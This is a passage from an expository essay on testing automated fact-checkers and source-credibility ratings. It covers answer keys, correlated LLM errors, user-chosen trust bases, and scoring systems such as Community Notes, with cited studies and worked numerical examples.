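A language model could rate the thousands of sites that no volunteer has reviewed. Ge and colleagues built a program that sorts outlets into high, medium and low credibility, and it matched human labels 70% of the time. Those labels came from a data set based on Media Bias/Fact Check, the same site whose gaps the program was meant to fill, so a user who consulted both would still be relying on one group of volunteers. In one of its mistakes, the program rated the website Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and a fact-checking model then relied on that site and gave the wrong answer about whether the British deficit had fallen under the Conservatives.

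Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.50 with those of human experts. Larger models more often declined to rate sources on which they had little information, and smaller ones made more errors. All nine showed a liberal lean when rating American outlets, and telling a model to answer as a partisan pushed its ratings strongly towards that side. Newer models may behave differently. Measuring a lean also requires an answer key for how the outlets should score, and a different key could make the lean look larger or smaller.

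Models that agree more with one another than with people may be making the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

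In an extreme case from Ge and colleagues' tests, three models each answered a question once for every retrieved passage and took the most common answer as their verdict. On 287 claims where people had confirmed that the evidence conflicted, all three models scored 82.93% for accuracy and 49.07 on the measure that gives true and false claims equal weight. Those two scores are possible together only if each model correctly rejected all 236 false claims but also rejected 49 of the 51 true ones. Since each model accepted only two true claims, a majority vote of the three would have rejected at least 48 of the 51. The models read the same passages and used the same voting rule, which probably explains more of this than any similarity in their training. A panel of judges that all read the same search results has the same weakness.

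Shared errors weaken a panel in two ways. Suppose three judges each classify 80% of true-or-false claims correctly. In the first column below, they make mistakes independently. In the second, all three misjudge the same tenth of the claims, and their other mistakes are independent.

| | Independent mistakes | One claim in ten fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict is right | 89.6% | 86.9% |
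| All three agree but are wrong, as a share of unanimous verdicts | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| Best possible accuracy with many more judges | Nearly 100% | 90% |

The majority verdict's accuracy falls by less than three points, so the damage is easy to miss. But a unanimous verdict is nine times as likely to be wrong, and adding judges can't fix the claims that every judge gets wrong. A builder can estimate how much the judges' errors overlap by counting how often they make the same mistake on claims whose answers come from another source.

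### Claims with observable outcomes

Some claims can eventually be checked without relying on any rater's opinion. A laboratory can measure the lead in tap water, a court register shows whether a judge ruled against a company, and an election count shows how close a poll came. We still have to trust whoever produces these results, but a laboratory measures the lead without consulting the ratings site or judging the news site. Media Bias/Fact Check itself uses outcomes when it rates polling companies. It bases 70% of a pollster's bias score on how far the pollster's past polls leaned relative to election results, as calculated by the website Silver Bulletin.

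Other claims never get such an answer. No record shows whether a headline was misleading, what a politician intended, or what would have happened under a different law. Ratings of political bias also lack a definitive answer, and Media Bias/Fact Check says there is no accepted scientific formula for them.

Many claims contain both kinds of question. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. Pay records show that salaries hadn't changed since 2009, which settles the main point. Snopes therefore chose "False", but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. No measurement could decide how much the budget increase should count. The one contradiction that Lee and colleagues found is similar. Ben Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship, and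 the two organisations disagreed about whether "anyone" meant illegal immigrants or everybody.

A test based on outcomes should therefore use the narrow, factual part of a claim. It is little help in testing how well a program judges slant or context. For that, the builder has to go back to human raters and accept that they may disagree.

### A procedure for testing

The following steps won't remove the need to trust a key, but they show how much a result depends on the choice of one:

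1. **Name the key and its date.** "Matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings in August 2026" is a claim that others can examine, while "85% accurate" is not. The date matters because the site changed its method in January 2025, after Schlichtkrull had collected the background checks that Nichols and colleagues later reused.
2. **Find the key's own sources.** If the program and the key both read PolitiFact, they will agree about many outlets for that reason alone. The builder can rerun the test with the shared source blocked and see how far the score falls.
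3. **Keep the key out of retrieval.** The builder should block the key, pages that quote it and lists derived from it, such as the Iffy Index. Schlichtkrull, who used such a block, inspected 20 examples and found no leaks. Nichols and colleagues used a similar block, but added the outside pages that the volunteers' texts cited, which gave the models some of the key's own evidence. Blocking a site also doesn't erase what a model learned from it in training, so outlets that the key first rated after the model's training make a fairer test.
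4. **Test on claims that records or measurements settled later.** The builder should choose the claims before knowing the outcomes, and preferably use ones that nobody had settled when the model's training ended. Otherwise the model may simply remember the answers.
5. **Add a second key built in a different way.** A study of web searches, *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, classified sites with both NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, so that its results wouldn't depend on one organisation's definition of "unreliable". Both organisations rate whole outlets, however. Ad Fontes Media builds an outlet's score from ratings of individual articles and shows, and a key made from settled claims differs even more.
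6. **Report the results under each key**, and look closely at the cases where the keys disagree.

To see why the last step matters, suppose a builder tests two programs on 100 news sites, using two answer keys. Program A rates any site without a named owner as unreliable, while Program B rates sites by how their past claims turned out. Eighty of the sites name their owners, and the two keys agree on those. The other 20 are small sites with no named owner. The first key comes from a ratings site that penalises secrecy, and it lists all 20 as unreliable. The second is based on laboratory results and public records, which show that 15 of the 20 had reported accurately.

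| Sites on which the program matches the key | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 sites with named owners, either key | 72 | 68 |
| 20 sites without named owners, ratings key | 20 | 5 |
| 20 sites without named owners, records key | 5 | 16 |
| **All 100 sites, ratings key** | **92** | **73** |
| **All 100 sites, records key** | **77** | **84** |

Program A wins easily under the ratings key and loses under the records key. A builder who had used only the ratings key would have released Program A, which would tell the resident to ignore the report about lead if the local news site didn't name its owner. The records key isn't necessarily right either, because it covers only claims that somebody could measure or look up. The whole reversal comes from 20 sites, so the builder knows to spend the next few weeks checking those by hand.

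## Letting users choose where trust begins

Changing the answer key reversed the ranking of Program A and Program B, and users may have good reasons to prefer different keys. A builder can let each user choose which sources to start from. Schlichtkrull suggests that users expand background checks themselves, in whatever direction they want, but the suggestion takes up only one sentence of the paper and leaves most of the design open.

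If the user chooses one source to open at each layer, checking three layers takes about ten minutes, whereas checking every source would take 107 days. The drawback is that people check what they already suspect. The resident who asked about lead in the tap water will probably want to know who owns the water company and not think to look up the librarian.

To turn the expanded pages into a verdict, the program also has to know where the user is willing to stop:

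1. The user names a trust base.
2. The program looks for chains of support that run from members of the base to an answer.
3. It gives a verdict relative to the base, such as "supported, if you trust the library".
4. It shows every chain it used, with links to the pages.
5. It removes each source in turn, recalculates, and names any source whose removal changes the verdict.

The last step needs no new searches. If the chains contain 12 sources, the program repeats a short calculation 12 times.

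### Two trust bases and one water supply

Suppose the legal limit for lead is 10 micrograms per litre. The news site reports 20, and the water company measured 8 in its own tests. The resident and a neighbour both ask the program whether the water contains too much lead.

| | Resident | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Trust base | Library, hospital, county laboratory | Water regulator, county laboratory |
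| Chain of support | The library and the hospital both recommend the ratings site, which gives the news site a high grade | The regulator approves the company's testing |
| Verdict relative to the base | Too much lead | Within the limit |
| Sources whose removal changes the verdict | Ratings site, news site | Regulator, company |

Both chains of trust that support the report run through the same two websites, so the resident's two reasons to believe it are less separate than they seem. The resident would still have the same verdict if either the library or the hospital were removed, but would have none without the ratings site. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the smallest number of sources whose removal breaks every chain equals the largest number of chains that share no source. For the resident that number is 1, which measures support better than the number of endorsements does.

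The two verdicts don't mean that the water is unsafe for one person and safe for the other. They describe what each has reason to believe, and at most one is right about any particular tap. (Both measurements could be correct, since lead often comes from pipes in or near a building.)

The most useful result is that both trust bases include the county laboratory. It hasn't tested the water yet, so it doesn't affect either verdict, but the program can show that a test there would give both people an answer they have reason to accept. If their bases had nothing in common, the program could at least show them where their disagreement starts.

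### What professional fact-checkers want to see

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about what an automated tool should explain. All ten stressed linking to their sources and tools so that readers could repeat the check. Some avoided paid software because readers couldn't use it. The interviewees wanted an automated tool to show which sources it searched, which search terms it used and why it chose its evidence. They preferred original documents, such as court records and official statistics, to news reports about them.

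These requests fit the design well, especially the step that removes sources. One Polish fact-checker said that a bare confidence score of 70% would make them more sceptical. They would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as that the evidence came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Removing sources can provide a reason of that kind by showing, for example, that the verdict depends on the ratings site.

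The interviews also reveal a risk in showing only the successful chains. Several participants acknowledged that a published fact-check usually presents messy research as a straight path. If the program found no mention of the news site in three of the resident's trusted sources, it should report those searches too. It should also keep the explanation readable. One journalist recalled a tool whose explanation was a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which the journalist couldn't understand.

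### People as a trust base

*Leveraging Structured Trusted-Peer Assessments to Combat Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and Karger, 2022) describes Trustnet, a small social network where a user's trust base can consist of other people. The idea came from an episode on Facebook in which a doctor kept commenting on anti-vaccine posts to explain why they were false. Each comment led Facebook to show the posts to more of the doctor's friends. On Trustnet, the doctor would mark a post as inaccurate, and people who trust the doctor could have it flagged or filtered out. Users choose whom to trust separately from whom to follow, because people often follow accounts they don't believe.

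Fourteen people used Trustnet for a week. Some set their filters to show only articles that people they trusted had confirmed, but others used the filters to find disputed articles.

Jahanbakhsh and Karger (2024), in *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation*, extended the system to the rest of the web. Their extension colours a page by the user's own assessment if there is one, otherwise by the assessments of people the user trusts, and otherwise by those of people the user follows. The page is green if the assessments are all "accurate", red if they are all "inaccurate" and orange if they are mixed. They decided against shading the colour by the share of votes, because a lone dissenter would then be invisible. The drawback is that one careless person among them can turn a well-supported page orange.

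In a two-week trial, 32 people submitted 641 assessments. They gave the tool an average score of 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how useful it would be if many people adopted it. But the trial hardly tested the choice of a trust base. With so few users, participants would rarely have seen each other's assessments, so the researchers had everyone follow everyone else from the start. Some participants then worried about biased assessors and bots, although they could have solved this by unfollowing those accounts.

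The trial suggests that a trust base should depend on the topic. Of the 25 people who completed a follow-up survey, 17 wanted to hear from medical professionals about health. On foreign affairs, eight named journalists and seven named other users, such as people who live in the country concerned. Trustnet, however, has a single trust setting for all topics.

Relying on friends also leaves most pages without an assessment. Jahanbakhsh and Karger suggest training a program to predict how the people a user trusts would assess a page, or extending the user's trust to those whom these people trust. The second option spreads trust from a separate seed list for each user, so trust still becomes less informative with distance from the seeds.

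The social network Bluesky has offered a related choice since 2024. Anyone can run a service that labels posts or accounts, and users decide which services to subscribe to and whether a label hides a post or only adds a warning. The company's moderation service stays on in its official app, so users there can add other services but can't replace it.

### Choosing how to investigate

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checker that lets users choose how to investigate a claim but not whom to trust. Users can look up the source, find earlier fact-checks, break the claim into smaller questions, or compare the best arguments for and against it. The source lookup always relies on Media Bias/Fact Check and Freedom House, which rates countries on political freedom. One participant tried to find out who owned a trust connected with a claim and was "directed back to the original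 question". That participant wanted the expandable check Schlichtkrull proposed.

In the main experiment, 961 Americans judged claims under one of four conditions. About ten days later, those who returned judged five new claims without help:

| Condition | Correct in the first session | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Althea, choosing how to investigate | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Althea, reading a finished verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
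| Searching without Althea | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Reading unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Althea helped a lot while people were using it, but ten days later its users judged new claims no better than people who had read unrelated news. Those who had searched for themselves did much better. That comparison is weaker than it looks because Churina and colleagues recruited the self-search group separately, and only 46% of it returned, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. If the people who dropped out were much worse at judging claims, dropout could explain the lead. They would have had to average about 47% to erase the lead over the finished-verdict group, assuming that group's dropouts resembled those who stayed.

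If the result holds up, builders can't expect people to get better at choosing sources just by using a fact-checker. A user who starts with a poor trust base may still have it a year later.

### A guarantee for every honest group

Users wouldn't have to name a trust base if the program could work out from their feedback whom each of them should listen to. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a protocol that does this. In each round, two of N users get a chance to interact. If both accept, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and reports it. One of the two can be a passive item, such as a news article, that always accepts.

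Take any group H whose members follow the protocol. Its benchmark, OPT(H), is what the members would have earned by always interacting with one another and never with outsiders. After T rounds, the protocol guarantees that on average, ignoring a constant factor,

- payoff(H) ≥ OPT(H) − ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3)

The guarantee holds for every such group at once, and nobody needs to know in advance who belongs to which group. When the items are articles, H contains a group of readers together with the articles that serve them best. (When two users interact, the payoffs must also be equal on average, or the users must be able to pay each other to even them out.)

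The protocol keeps a table of the probability P that each pair will interact, which starts at 1 for every pair. After each round, a learning algorithm chooses a "join" value J and a "cut" value C for each pair and updates the table:

- new P = (1 − J − C) × P + J

The proof, in outline, goes like this:

1. The learning algorithm does nearly as well as if it had used the best fixed set of joins and cuts throughout.
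2. For any group H, one possible set joins its members to one another and cuts them off from outsiders.
3. If H were earning much less than its benchmark, that set would have done much better than the algorithm did.
4. This contradicts line 1, so no group earns much less than its benchmark.

Groups with opposite preferences can therefore coexist. Suppose half of all readers gain 1 from every article on site X and lose 1 from every article on site Y, and the reverse is true for the other half. Both sites average zero. But the table has a separate entry for each reader and site, so it can send the first half to X and the second half to Y.

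Such a strong guarantee requires a lot of data. With k rounds per user and an honest share α, each honest user falls short of the benchmark by about ρ ÷ (α × k^(1/3)) per round. If a quarter of the users are honest, reducing this shortfall to a tenth of ρ takes about 64,000 rounds per user. Christiano thinks the bound can probably be improved, which would reduce the number to about 1,600. The size of the community doesn't matter, but each dishonest user can do some damage, and the bounds aren't tight enough to discourage someone from creating thousands of sybils. The protocol also assumes that users report their payoffs honestly, even though they can gain by understating them.

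For fact-checking, the bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a payoff. If readers give high scores to articles that confirm their opinions, the protocol will reliably find them more such articles. A builder could base the payoffs on laboratory results and public records, but would then need trusted answers again.

### Why people choose sources that agree with them

The same problem affects trust bases that users name themselves. In MIT CSAIL's *Empowering social media users to assess content helps fight misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh acknowledges that people could end up seeing only information from like-minded sources. One participant in the browser trial dismissed a study ("Of COURSE it's going to be a flawed study!") because a group that promotes LGBTQ rights had carried it out.

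People can end up there without being lazy or dishonest. Suppose the neighbour holds ten opinions, each with 80% confidence, and judges new websites by whether they agree with them. This is the earlier test of checker A against checker B, with the neighbour's opinions in place of B. Agreement on all ten again raises the odds that a site is accurate to about 50 to 1, and disagreement on all ten lowers them to about 1 to 700. Someone with the opposite opinions would use the same arithmetic and reach the opposite conclusions about the same sites. Both calculations are correct given the starting beliefs, and neither shows which person started out wrong.

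The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles" (2020), distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. In a bubble, people don't hear other views, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, they may hear them often but have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. Contact with outsiders can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. If a campaign group has told its members that the water company pays the county laboratory to lie, they will take a clean result from the laboratory as proof that the group was right.

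Nguyen thinks that escaping an echo chamber may require people to set aside their beliefs about whom to trust and start again. A program that takes the trust base for granted won't cause that, but it could recompute the verdict without the claims that members of the base make about outsiders. If the verdict changes, the program can report that the original depended on the group's accusation against the laboratory, which the user can then check separately.

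Going back to one score for everybody also has problems. Paolo Massa and Paolo Avesani studied Epinions, a product-review site where users could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. Prost reports that they found a significant share of users were controversial, meaning that some people trusted them and others didn't. If 60% of readers trust a reviewer and 40% don't, a majority score recommends the reviewer to everyone and is wrong for 40%. A score based on the people each reader trusts can suit both groups. Massa and Avesani described the choice as a balance between the tyranny of the majority and echo chambers.

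Personal scores are fairly clearly better for film reviews, because two people can both be right about whether a critic suits them. The amount of lead in a water sample doesn't depend on who is asking. If the resident and the neighbour disagree about it and each gets a personal score that agrees with them, at least one of them is being misled, though a majority score could mislead them both.

### How a novice can choose between experts

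Someone who isn't a chemist may still be able to choose sensibly between two chemists. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use. A program could show them to users who are about to add a source to their trust base:

| Evidence | In the water case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments, and how well they answer each other | The company never explains why it tested only new buildings | A skilled debater can look better than a careful scientist |
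| Agreement from other experts | Three more chemists accept the company's figures | They may be repeating the first chemist |
| Other experts' assessments of them, including credentials | A university gave one chemist a doctorate | The novice has to trust the university |
| Interests and biases | The company loses money if the water is unsafe | Both sides may have something to gain |
| Track records | Later tests confirmed one chemist's earlier warnings | Few past claims may be easy to check |

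Goldman argues that extra supporters add no evidence if they would have repeated the first expert's opinion whether it was true or false. Relying on assessments of the experts leads back into the regress, since somebody has to check whoever made those assessments.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but they can go outside on the day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A program should therefore put a source's record on settled claims first.

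Some subjects have no such test. In "Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers" (2020), Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if only people who are already good at it can recognise who else is good at it. Nguyen's main examples are morality and art. A beginner with poor moral judgement will tend to choose advisers with poor moral judgement, learn from them and choose even worse ones next time. When a user asks whether a politician's speech was unfair, a program has no equivalent of the eclipse to show them. In such cases, it should show the arguments and omit the verdict.

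### Defaults, rival bases and warnings

Many people won't want to name a trust base, so a builder will probably need to provide a default. This helps users who would otherwise choose badly or give up. But if most people keep the default, whoever writes it decides most of the verdicts, and letting users choose makes little difference. The browser trial gives some reason to expect that most will keep it, since some participants seemed unaware that they could unfollow one another even though the researchers had told them. A builder can limit the harm by publishing the default list and choosing sources with good records on claims that measurements later settled.

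The program could also show what the verdict would be under a rival trust base. This may be the first sign of other evidence for someone in an epistemic bubble, but someone in an echo chamber may see it only as what the enemy thinks. *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation* reports an experiment in which 4,000 Democrats and Republicans in 80 communities rated in turn whether messages were true. Seeing earlier ratings helped later raters tell true messages from false ones when the two parties were well mixed. When the parties were segregated, earlier ratings made people worse at judging false messages, because the first raters shared the message's slant. The experiment didn't test rival trust bases directly, but it suggests that users need to see ratings from outside their own group early on.

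The program must also choose which rivals to show. Giving equal space to a base consisting of one conspiracy website would suggest a serious dispute where there isn't one. The extension by Jahanbakhsh and Karger offers up to ten assessors the user doesn't already follow or trust, choosing those trusted by the most people on the platform. This reintroduces a majority score. I would instead choose rivals by their records on settled claims, although this requires an answer key that both sides accept.

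The program can more easily warn users when a verdict rests on a single source, because Menger's theorem gives the count. Both the resident and the neighbour would get this warning. But a single laboratory measurement is better evidence than five news sites that copied one another, and most local stories have only one original source. If the program warns about nearly everything, people will learn to ignore it. The program should name the source and explain what kind it is. The count is also reliable only if the program knows about shared ownership, which generated background checks often miss.

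### Notes that opposed groups both find helpful

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), takes nearly the opposite approach. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. Nobody names a trust base, and the platform shows everyone the notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Jahanbakhsh and Karger object to such systems because the result applies even to users who disagree with how the platform reached it.

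Stefan Wojcik and colleagues, who worked on the system at Twitter, published its scoring model in 2022. The model predicts each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

- rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings. The algorithm finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. Raters don't have to state their politics, because it infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom. If a note is popular only with one side, the last term accounts for most of its popularity and its helpfulness score stays low. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of about 0.40 to appear.

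Suppose μ is 0.3, raters are neither lenient nor harsh, and their viewpoints are +1 or −1. Of the 100 raters, 90 are on the first side and 10 on the second:

| | Average rating, first side | Average rating, second side | Average of all 100 | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but only Note B appears. The table leaves out the penalty, which would lower the scores somewhat. Outvoting the other side no longer works, so an attacker has to win over people on both sides or imitate them. Fact-checkers sometimes use the same principle. One told Warren and colleagues that everyone on the team must agree before they publish an article, because their different points of view reduce the risk of bias.

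Published notes seem to be mostly accurate. In 2024 a team led by John Ayers reported in the medical journal JAMA that about 97% of 205 published notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The study left out notes that the scoring model rejected, so it doesn't show how much the model contributes. If 97% of the rejected notes were accurate too, requiring cross-group approval didn't make the published notes more accurate. Most proposed notes never appear, and those that do may come too late. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that introducing the system had not significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts, probably because the notes arrived after most of the sharing was over.

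Approval from both sides can be good evidence that a note is true, though false notes can get it too. Suppose a true note is approved by 90% of raters on the side it favours and 30% on the other, while a false note is approved by 60% and 5%. If the program picks one rater from each side at random, both will approve a true note 27% of the time and a false one 3% of the time. Approval from both then multiplies the odds that a note is true by nine, but requiring it rejects almost three quarters of true notes.

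These numbers change when both sides share a mistake. In a town where people of every political view are proud of their water, a false note that calls it perfectly safe might persuade 80% of raters on each side, and a true note about lead only 20%. Two raters, one from each side, would then both approve the false note 64% of the time and the true one 4% of the time, so cross-group approval would be evidence against a note. The scoring model can't detect the shared mistake from the ratings, because it treats whatever opposed groups agree on as helpful. A water test could reveal it, but only if someone on either side thought the water was worth testing.
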